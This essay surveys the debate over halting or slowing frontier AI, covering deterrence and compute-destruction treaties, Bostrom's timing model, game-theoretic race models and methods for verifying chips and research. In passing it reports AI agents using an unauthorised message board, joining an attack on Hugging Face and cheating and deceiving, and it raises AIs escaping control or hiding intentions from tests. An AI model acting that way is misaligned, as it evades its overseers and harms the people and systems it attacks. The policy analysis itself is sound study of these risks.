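MAIM rests partly on the fear that superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else. Fearon doubts that superintelligence would give anyone such power over a nuclear-armed country. The owner would need either to destroy all of that country's nuclear weapons before any could be launched or to build an almost perfect defence against them.

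A successful first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles and destroy them at nearly the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and other parts would all have to work, and no one could rehearse the operation under real conditions. Better software would not remove those obstacles. The defender could also add decoys, disconnect more of its nuclear command system from outside networks, or have commanders choose plans by tossing a coin, the result of which no intelligence can predict without the relevant physical information.

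A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because a bomb doesn't have to arrive on a missile. Fearon points out that smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and that a desperate government could smuggle in small nuclear bombs the same way. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

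If Fearon is right, a lead in AI would not let the United States conquer China, however much richer America became. China would then have less reason to sabotage American projects, and the United States would have less to gain from racing. He expects AI to do more harm by helping individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons and spread distrust. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) is similarly sceptical and cites MAIM as an example of hype about military AI.

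Pruet and colleagues offer a scenario that supports the opposite view. If AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster by 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines had made its first patrol. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and Fearon's chapter includes the possible response of keeping missile submarines in large inland lakes such as Superior or Baikal. But a country could be vulnerable while it built and moved its new forces, and Fearon accepts that such a scramble would be costly and dangerous.

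Leaders might also act on a false belief. Karl Mueller, who co-wrote the RAND commentary on MAIM, argues in the same collection as Fearon that stability depends on what governments expect AI to do, regardless of what it can actually do. A general who wrongly believed a rival was about to disarm his country could recommend an attack.

A more important limit of Fearon's argument is that he says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own. A nuclear arsenal may deter the United States from invading China, but nobody knows whether it would deter an AI that had escaped its makers' control. His chapter therefore weakens the case for sabotage based on fear of American power much more than the case based on fear of losing control of AI.

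### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A backs a treaty between the United States and China with the threat of destruction. Both countries would keep building chips during the slowdown, so they could race with far more computing power if the deal collapsed. To prevent this, each would put its new data centres where the other could destroy them, the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also need a regular encrypted message from the rival government to keep working. If either country caught the other cheating, it could stop sending the messages and bomb the other's data centres.

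Hendrycks complained publicly that this "mutually assured compute destruction" was a version of MAIM and that the team had not cited his paper, although he had raised the matter with them before publication. The team called the omission an oversight and promised to add a footnote. The ideas are clearly related, but a treaty removes some of MAIM's problems because both sides would have agreed on the line, inspectors would monitor it, and each side would have a ready means of destroying the other's chips.

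Serious difficulties remain, including the growing stock of chips. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, compares this stock to dry wood piled up near a fire. Computing power would increase about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the plan's estimate, every tenfold increase would make an uncontrolled burst of AI progress about five times faster. A burst that would have taken a year without the deal would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day by 2040.

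At that speed, inspectors would have to detect cheating almost immediately, and the other country would have to respond within hours. The cheater might already have copied its best model elsewhere or disabled the shutdown mechanism. If a third power such as Europe reached the frontier and placed some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them.

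Forethought worries most about whether leaders would carry out the threat. Under MAD, fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking, but here it could stop a country from enforcing the treaty, because if China destroyed America's data centres, the United States would destroy China's. To prevent quick rebuilding, each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

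China would also fall further behind the United States if it carried out its threat. Under Plan A, China would have 20% of the world's computing power in 2040 and the United States 35%. Both countries would keep their older chips in storage, safe from destruction, but the United States would own 80% of those and China only 8%. China would therefore go from more than half as much computing power as the United States to a tenth as much. Its leaders would do this only if they were convinced that letting the Americans continue was even worse, most plausibly because they expected the resulting AI to escape everyone's control.

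A false alarm could also be disastrous. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that exposed data centres would tempt governments to strike first or seize them. After a warning, a president who might lose most of the economy within hours has much less time to wait for better information than one whose missile submarines are safely at sea. Canada and Mongolia would also have to agree to host data centres that would be targets.

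Forethought suggests that highly reliable AIs could bomb the data centres automatically when they detected a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but it would let machines decide to wreck the world economy, even though the plan's purpose is to find out whether they can be trusted with that kind of decision. Forethought also suggests that countries stop adding chips and let AI improve slowly through better software. There would then be less to destroy and less reason to fear rapid progress if the deal failed, although secret projects could obtain software more easily than chips.

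### The political support that deterrence needs

Some kinds of deterrence need very little public support. As Hendrycks and Khoja note, intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks as part of their normal work. The agencies could keep doing so after an election or a long period without accidents, when a treaty might lose votes in a legislature. But covert sabotage is the kind of deterrence that seems most likely to slow a project without stopping it.

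A leader might have to risk war to stop a project, and public opinion would affect both sides of that confrontation. Delaney thinks Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI. That would help a president back down if China threatened American data centres, but it would also make an American threat against Chinese data centres less believable.

The measures that keep deterrence stable would also need domestic political support. Companies would have to build data centres in remote places, accept foreign inspectors and leave expensive equipment exposed. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied Washington to remove export controls on its chips. The industry would fight much harder against the destruction of its data centres than against a limit on sales.

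Deterrence can replace some of the trust between rival governments, but each government would still need political support at home. A government can keep nuclear submarines at sea for decades without convincing anyone that a nuclear attack would be terrible. To maintain a threat of war over another country's AI research, it would have to keep convincing its own officials, and then their successors, that the research was dangerous enough to justify a war.

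## The case against halting or restricting development

Many opponents of a halt agree that superintelligence could be dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the danger to a wide audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he expects superintelligence by 2030. Both think a badly timed pause could leave the world in more danger, and Bostrom adds that waiting would lead to deaths. Other opponents expect AI to change society slowly enough for ordinary laws to keep up.

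### What a year's delay costs

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to a risky heart operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it he will die of heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases that kill most of them and reverse ageing. In this paper he considers only people alive now.

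His simplest calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately would then give people longer lives, on average, than never launching it if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. That holds for any x below about 97%. The answer depends heavily on the 1,400 years, though. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%.

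Most supporters of a halt would build superintelligence eventually, so the more useful question is how long to wait while research makes it safer. Bostrom's formula for the best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Here p is the risk of extinction if someone launched today, r is the rate at which research reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The table applies the formula with his death rates of 2.5% before launch and 0.07% after.

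| Risk today | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting achieves little when safety research is very slow, and when it is very fast, the work is soon done. Bostrom's more detailed models also mostly recommend short pauses, and they put the pause at the end of development because researchers would learn most once they had the finished system to test. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is an argument against a halt today, but the approach requires someone to be able to stop a company that has just built AGI, when the temptation to launch would be greatest.

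The underlying trade-off is simpler than the model. If superintelligence would prevent every death, a year's delay is worth it for people now alive only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the world's 8.2 billion. Lowering the risk from 10% to 9% would save 82 million people on average, more than the 62 million who would die during the delay. Lowering it only to 9.5% would save 41 million on average, so the delay would not be worth it.

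This is a lower bar than the one in Bostrom's model. His 2.5% death rate fits an average of 40 remaining years, but the world's population is fairly young, and far fewer than 2.5% of people die each year. Using 0.75% in his formula lengthens the eight-month delay in the middle row to about eleven years. Eleven years is slightly too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the correction is still large and strengthens the case for waiting.

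The risk reduction needed to justify a delay is even smaller if the benefit is doubtful. If superintelligence had an even chance of ending these deaths, a year's delay would need to cut the risk by only 0.375 percentage points. The required reduction would also shrink if narrower medical AI found the cures first, as Aguirre hopes. Bostrom accepts that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch AGI.

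Counting future people changes the result far more. If humanity's future would otherwise hold 99 people for each one alive today, and a year's delay did them no harm, the delay would need to cut the risk by only 0.0075 points. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be justified on this view. He sets the view aside in the new paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and warns in his preface to the forum version that an overall answer would have to include other factors. Delay could also harm future people, since a war or an engineered disease could end humanity in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs such dangers against the risk from AI and finds that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

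A delay also postpones economic growth, but this adds little to the argument. In Bostrom's model, making life after superintelligence 1,000 times better, rather than modestly better, barely changes the best date, because even with the modest improvement the main concern is surviving to enjoy it.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never asks whether people would agree to the operation. He thinks most would refuse even a small risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. His objection exposes a weakness in the surgery comparison, because a patient chooses for himself. But a halt would also impose a choice on people who are dying and might want to take the risk.

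### A pause needs a purpose

When Sanders called for an immediate pause in September, he quoted Patel's description of the AI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Patel replied that pausing now would make an AI takeover more likely, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). "Pause to do what?" he asked. He would support a pause just before AIs began to improve themselves rapidly, if its purpose was to make sure those AIs were closely monitored and able to align their successors. Bostrom argues that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another one when it would help.

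Engineers make complicated things safe by testing them and fixing the faults they find. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) argued that a pause would leave safety researchers testing their ideas on old models. She pointed out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had no general system to study and worked mostly on theory, which she thinks achieved little and spread some misleading ideas.

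She also expected capability to jump suddenly when a pause ended, because hardware would have kept improving (a compute overhang), leaving little time to correct mistakes. During the pause, work would move to countries with looser rules, or to illegal labs that rented computers abroad. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* noted in its account of the 2023 debate that the companies that care most about safety would be the most likely to comply.

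Events have supported part of this argument. If the 2023 letter had led to a lasting halt, nobody could have studied the agents that now cheat and deceive, and Amodei makes much the same point. But Belrose also found it hard to imagine GPT-4 being substantially more aligned than it was, and she expected training to remove most secret plots. Training did not prevent about 1,200 OpenAI agents from using an unauthorised message board in July 2026, or around 700 of them from joining the attack on Hugging Face. Her objection about old models is also much weaker now, because a halt today would leave researchers with these much more capable models to study.

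Supporters of a pause have given Patel specific answers. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, spoke for himself in an interview for Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). He would have the labs stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence still in development, and the labs could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, then trying to negotiate a slowdown. If China was determined to race anyway, the United States would resume development, as slowly as it could without losing.

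Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) treats the ability to restrain AI as one of three things safety depends on, along with progress in safety research and good estimates of the risk. That view supports the AI employees' request in July to develop ways to slow down before they are needed, even if Patel is right about the timing.

Stopping is harder to justify for a company acting alone. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, argues that without a global pause, careful companies should keep their lead and use it at the last moment, when they can do alignment research with AIs close to superintelligence. If they stop now, they may have no lead left. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody followed. That would limit the loss, but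 Irving admits that deciding when to resume would depend on ambiguous evidence, which companies tend not to act on. A company with impatient investors could easily decide after a month that nobody was following.

### Surveillance, and a halt that nobody lifts

At a DealBook panel in November, Hendrycks, who proposed MAIM, called for a pause in frontier training. The entrepreneur Max Hodak answered that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

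Matthew Barnett set out the reasoning behind this fear in 2023. Dangerous training becomes cheaper as chips and methods improve, and he suggested that human-level AI might eventually take only about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which cost around $1 million in 2023. To enforce a halt, inspectors would have to watch anyone who could afford that, and police would have to stop people from sharing ideas that are normally protected as free speech. Barnett concluded that a halt lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state, though he called this uncertain.

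His figure happens to match the MIRI draft's ceiling for new models. The draft would require monitoring only for chip clusters above 16 H100s, but officials would have to lower that threshold over time or accept that more people could break the rules unnoticed. A five-year halt would therefore need much less surveillance than a fifty-year one.

Barnett also gave a 10–50% chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. A temporary pause could become permanent by default if companies had to prove their systems safe, because no known test can rule out an AI that hides its intentions. A longer pause would also mean a bigger jump when it ended, and that would be another reason to extend it. His example was Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011, which became part of a plan to close every plant.

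Bostrom compares leaders who keep delaying AI development to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Leaders who are neither very old nor very ill may always prefer to wait a little longer, and their successors may feel the same. Competition would usually end the delay, but it could not if one international body controlled the timing.

Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, finds the fear of a permanent ban baffling. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she compares it to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put you out, in case you can never get warm again. She argues that if superintelligence is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it. This is a good answer, but for a 60-year-old who hopes for Bostrom's cures, a fifty-year delay would be as bad as a permanent ban.

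Opponents sometimes argue both that a halt would collapse and that it would never end. Belrose, for example, doubts that a global pause could work, and thinks one that did work would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. These claims are consistent, but confidence in one limits confidence in the other. Someone who is 80% sure that a halt would collapse within ten years can give it at most a 20% chance of lasting forever.

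### Keeping democracies ahead

American officials more often object that restricting AI would help China. Vice President Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) makes a more careful case for staying ahead of China. It argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which limited how far they could go, and that powerful AI could remove that limit.

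The company thinks democracies could secure a lead of 12–24 months if they closed loopholes in chip export controls and stopped Chinese labs from copying the abilities of American models. It cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Anthropic also argues that an American lead would make AI safer, because in a close race companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate. Safety practices at Chinese labs are also weaker. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic supports safety talks with China, but expects them to go best if the United States is well ahead.

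Most of this is an argument for export controls, which can widen the lead without making American companies speed up. It also fits Amodei's later call for a slower pace, because a country with a two-year lead can use up to that much time for safety work. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, in which case even the lead Anthropic hopes for would be too short without a deal.

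In his 2025 essay *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that when rival countries each drop safety rules for fear that the other will win, both become less safe. Any advantage may also be brief. By one measure, the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Anthropic would answer that loopholes in the controls helped China catch up. That is plausible, but then the lead depends on closing loopholes that three administrations have left open.

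Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, warns in the RAND collection that unrestrained competition risks disaster because it encourages companies and countries to cut corners. Neglecting security is especially damaging, because a company that hurries to stay ahead of China and leaves its models easy to steal may give China the lead.

The case for staying ahead is a strong argument against a long halt by the United States alone. It is a much weaker argument against an agreement that also binds China, because such an agreement could preserve an American lead if inspectors could enforce it.

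### Getting through the dangerous period quickly

A slowdown could also prolong the uncertainty about who is ahead. Sarah Kreps thinks that uncertainty could be more dangerous than AGI itself, and if she is right, moving faster might be safer.

Suppose this uncertainty carries a 2% chance of war each year. Over three years, the total risk is about 6%, but if a slowdown stretches the uncertainty to fifteen years, the total rises to about 26%. The slowdown would have to cut the yearly risk to about 0.4% to keep the total at about 6%.

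Inspections might reduce the uncertainty between rival governments by showing each what the other was building. A slowdown without inspections probably wouldn't. Faster development, though, would help only if the end of the uncertainty were safer than the uncertainty itself. A government that saw its rival about to win might attack, as supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) expect, and it would have less time to check its intelligence first.

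### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the assumption that superintelligence is likely to arrive suddenly and escape control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners first had to reorganise the buildings and the work. Researchers may improve AI quickly, but companies need longer to turn it into useful products and to change how people work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Utah's acne pilot fits this account, since chatbots could suggest skin creams years before the state let an AI prescribe them.

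Narayanan and Kapoor would regulate how people use AI and make society better able to withstand its misuse. A request for help with a persuasive email often doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so they would put much of the defence elsewhere, for example in email filters. They oppose limiting powerful models to a few trusted developers, because that would concentrate power and leave society badly prepared if a model leaked.

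In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points on which they agreed with Kokotajlo and his colleagues. They accepted that alignment was unsolved, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They still doubted that companies would do so that soon. Their disagreement with supporters of a slowdown is therefore partly about timing, and rapid progress in 2026 has made Narayanan and Kapoor's position harder to defend.

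A plan is still needed even if forecasts are slower. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he still gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, a burst of self-improvement will produce AIs more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. They agreed that either probability is high enough to require a serious plan.

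Rules about how AI is used can also miss dangers that arise before a product reaches customers. OpenAI itself was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face. To prevent such attacks, a law regulating use would have to cover a company's own experiments, and it would then begin to resemble the controls on development that Narayanan and Kapoor want to avoid.

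## Whether rivals could trust each other to comply

Much of the case against restricting AI rests on the fear that a rival would ignore the restriction, or agree to it and cheat. That risk depends on what a government would gain by cheating and how likely the others would be to catch it in time.

### Two versions of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), describes two countries that each choose between developing AGI carefully and rushing. A country that rushes is more likely to be first, but if either one rushes, AGI becomes more dangerous for both.

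Suppose being first is worth 10 and second is worth 2, and a careful country has a one-in-four chance of beating a hasty one. If leaders subtract only 1 for the extra danger, the average results are as follows, with the American result first in each pair.

| | China is careful | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **The US is careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **The US rushes** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Whatever China does, the United States does better by rushing. The same is true for China, so both rush and each gets a payoff of 5, although each could have had 6 if neither had rushed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to AI companies too, because their employees say that any company that slowed down alone would lose too much.

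Now suppose that leaders put the cost of the danger at 4 and change nothing else.

| | China is careful | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **The US is careful** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **The US rushes** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each country now does best by being careful if the other is careful, and by rushing if the other rushes. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. In the RAND model, the dilemma becomes a stag hunt when

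c > (0.5 − x) × (A − B).

Here c is the harm from the danger, A and B are the values of being first and second, and x is the careful country's chance of beating a hasty one. With the numbers above, the change happens when c exceeds 2.

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs penalties, because each side wants to cheat even if it is sure the other won't. In a stag hunt, each side mainly needs reassurance. With the payoffs in the second table, the United States should be careful if it thinks China is more than 50% likely to be careful too. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses a more lopsided example, in which mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race only 1, so a chance of just over 11% is enough. It concludes that inspections could be far from perfect and still keep both sides to an agreement. This is right if both governments see the danger that way.

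### Which game the United States and China are playing

A forum essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a rule for telling whether the race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. If catastrophe would be k times as bad as winning would be good, the race is a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1/(1 + k). For a leader who thinks catastrophe would be nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, and at that chance catastrophe would have to be more than 19 times as bad. Anyone who counts the deaths of eight billion people would readily judge it that bad. But one reader commented that an individual leader might value winning enormously, because superintelligence could let them live almost forever instead of dying of old age.

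*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds a more detailed model, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In a winner-takes-all race between two level countries, both fairly sure that someone can build superintelligence, its formulas imply that the turning point comes when catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. The forum essay's rule would put it at 5.7. The model's figure is lower mainly because a country that pauses can still win safely later. If catastrophe is more than about nine times as bad as winning is good, each country would pause even if the other kept racing.

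The model gives less reason to expect compliance when one country is ahead. The leader can take safety measures and still stay ahead, while the country behind has more to gain from skipping them, so a leader with a large enough advantage may pause while its rival races. This complicates Plan A, which expects China to sign partly because it is behind, since being behind would also give China a stronger reason to cheat.

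Aguirre, whose institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, co-wrote the paper. The paper acknowledges that it treats each country as a single rational player, whereas an American president also has to think about the next election.

There is little evidence of what the US and Chinese governments believe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that so far only Washington appears to promote the idea of a race to superintelligence. A commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024. The evidence of what Beijing would do is weak, since it comes from one speech and one company's plan. Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in the speech, but the head of Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

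A government can also recognize the danger and still rush to build superintelligence because of what it believes about its rival. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build one. To change their minds, an agreement would have to lower the chance that China builds one to below 10%.

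### Hostility and information

An early model of the race shows how much hostility matters. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest score for ability minus safety wins, and the more safety it has given up, the likelier its AI is to cause a disaster. If no team knows how able anyone is, the risk of disaster is

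1 − μ / (e × n).

Here n is the number of teams and μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. Enmity, e, runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If the result is negative, the risk is zero. With μ and e both at 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If e falls to 0.5, the risk for two teams is zero.

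Knowing more about a rival can increase the risk. If the two bitter enemies each know exactly how capable the other is, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind sacrifices safety to stay ahead. Sarah Kreps, by contrast, worries more about uncertainty. The model includes no inspectors or agreement, so it does not show that verification would backfire. But it is a reason for inspectors to check whether a country is keeping the rules without publishing how good its AI is. It is also a reason to worry about Plan A's open research if the deal broke down.

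### How much detection is enough

A breakout is a return to forbidden development, in secret or openly, to gain a lead. Suppose that a successful breakout gains a country 10 and a detected one loses it 30. If p is the chance of detection, cheating is a bad bet when

p × 30 > (1 − p) × 10,

which means that p must be more than one in four. Inspectors could therefore miss most violations and still deter a government that calculated this way.

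The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends heavily on the stakes. If leaders expected to gain 100 from a successful breakout and lose 30 from a detected one, the chance of detection would have to exceed 77%. If they expected to gain 10 from success and lose only 10 if caught, because the other side would do little more than protest, it would have to exceed 50%. The penalty might be sanctions, sabotage or the rival's own return to the race, but it deters cheating only if leaders believe the rival would carry it out.

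*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) also considers the cost of monitoring. In its main example, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which is over three times the most that either country would pay for. The payoffs are illustrative, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between the monitoring needed to deter cheating and the monitoring needed to catch most of it. A supporter of a slowdown might accept a system that only makes cheating unattractive, but someone who expects a single superintelligence to kill everyone needs one that catches nearly every attempt, including one by a leader reckless enough to ignore the risk of detection.

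Rivals must also detect a breakout early enough to respond before it becomes decisive, and the time available shrinks as chips and algorithms improve.

Countries often keep agreements because they expect to deal with each other again and would lose future cooperation by cheating. This works less well for AGI, because whoever builds it first may no longer need anyone's cooperation. Abraham and colleagues find that repeated dealings help most when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. An agreement could therefore weaken as leaders came to believe that AGI was close.

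### Finding the chips

Verification, or each side checking that the other is keeping an agreement, would probably begin with chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could record new chips as they left the few factories that make them, and follow them to their destinations. Governments would declare their existing chips, and inspectors would then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. These checks need no new technology, so they could start as soon as governments agreed to let inspectors in.

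Future chips could report their location. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within five thousandths of a second must be within about 750 kilometres of it. Governments could then allow fewer inspection visits, but the chips would need much better protection against tampering.

### Telling training from ordinary use

Inspectors need to know what the chips are used for as well as where they are. A data centre used all day to answer customers' questions may also be able to train a new model.

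One method is to keep accounts of computing time. If 1,000 H100s run for thirty days, they provide 720,000 chip-hours. The owner would record every job, and inspectors would repeat a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trusted. If inspectors could confirm 700,000 chip-hours, the unconfirmed 20,000 would be about a fourteenth of the amount needed to reach the MIRI draft's training ceiling. They would then add up the unconfirmed hours from all the sites. The main obstacle is building computers that both Washington and Beijing would trust with their companies' code.

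Another method limits the connections between chips. During training, many chips work on one calculation and constantly exchange large amounts of data, but a chip answering a question only has to send out some text. Data centres could therefore keep chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones outside. The groups could serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and inspectors would never see the code. Better ways of training across slow connections would make the method less effective.

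### What is ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, each of which could eventually verify compliance on its own. The table also includes the site inspections that Scher and Thiergart describe.

| Method | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | Count declared chips and check that they stay put | Usable now, with access |
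| Whistleblower programmes | Protect and reward staff who report violations | Usable now |
| Interviews | Question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable now |
| National intelligence | Look for undeclared projects | Usable now |
| Devices that read the traffic between chips | Compare the data with the declared work | Needs research; one version might take under two years |
| Power meters and other sensors | Check that the declared work adds up | Needs research |
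| Security features inside chips | Record what each chip does | Needs research and perhaps new chips |

Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Within that range, they found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. But many of the devices these answers rely on have not yet been built or thoroughly tested against attack, and until they are, a determined government could probably evade them. Scher and Thiergart likewise say that most of their methods need years of research, though they think inspectors with enough access could often do the same job sooner.

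The verification methods that are ready depend mostly on people, and nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to cheat. If three independent methods each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, combining them would raise the chance to 66%. But a government that can frighten its engineers out of reporting a secret project can also frighten them into hiding it in an interview, so whistleblowing and interviews may fail together.

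### Checking limits on research

The MIRI draft would also forbid some research, which is harder to check than large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the new methods used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that needed fewer than eight H100s. The draft would miss experiments this small because it would monitor only groups of more than 16 H100s.

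Scher lists 28 ways to check such limits or support them. Whistleblower programmes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from several employees would be fairly easy to introduce. He points to the American securities regulator as a model. It gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He suggests that a whistleblower programme for AI might also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which could matter more than money to an engineer on a secret government project.

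Companies that have declared their work could accept resident inspectors, as every American nuclear power plant has done since 1978. An AI could also check a company's code and report only suspected violations, so that inspectors would not see the rest. Someone would have to make sure the AI was hard to fool.

Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need a lot of chips to test them. Inspectors could therefore check training runs at monitored sites for unfamiliar methods. This wouldn't prevent discoveries elsewhere, but it would make them hard to use in the largest data centres.

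Probably only tens of thousands of people do work that would need monitoring. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce it to 1–10% of its former level, though he calls this speculative. That reduction would also matter less if AIs did most of the research, because they are easier to copy and harder to notice than people. Monitoring AIs does raise fewer objections about privacy and rights than monitoring scientists, which a government could easily misuse to persecute its critics.

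Scher thinks the hardest problem is data centres that inspectors do not know exist. He remains unsure how easy it would be to verify limits on research, even though the MIRI draft, which he co-authored, relies on them.

### Inspection and secrets

Countries might reject even inspections that worked perfectly. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that it threatens the country's security, and that often no level of inspection does both. The Belfer Center's summary of a talk by Vaynman, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, notes that monitoring can reveal a country's other capabilities or possible targets. For example, a complete list of a country's data centres would help anyone planning to sabotage them.

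In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because of this conflict between checking compliance and protecting secrets, and they think an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would fail. An inspector in a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but one who examines a general AI model may learn about the country's army, intelligence agencies and most valuable companies.

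Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but not for superintelligence. They argue that a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, so inspectors could recognise it, and that the economy would not depend on a system nobody had built. Governments could also keep military AI away from inspected sites, and would accept some loss of secrecy if the danger were great enough.

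This is a fair reply if the agreement covers only a few enormous projects. It is much weaker for the MIRI draft, which would monitor clusters of 17 chips and review the code for medium-sized training runs. Even at the largest sites, companies now train frontier models for ordinary customers, so an inspector looking for superintelligence would see a lot of commercial work. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that control would become harder if better methods let developers use smaller or scattered sites.

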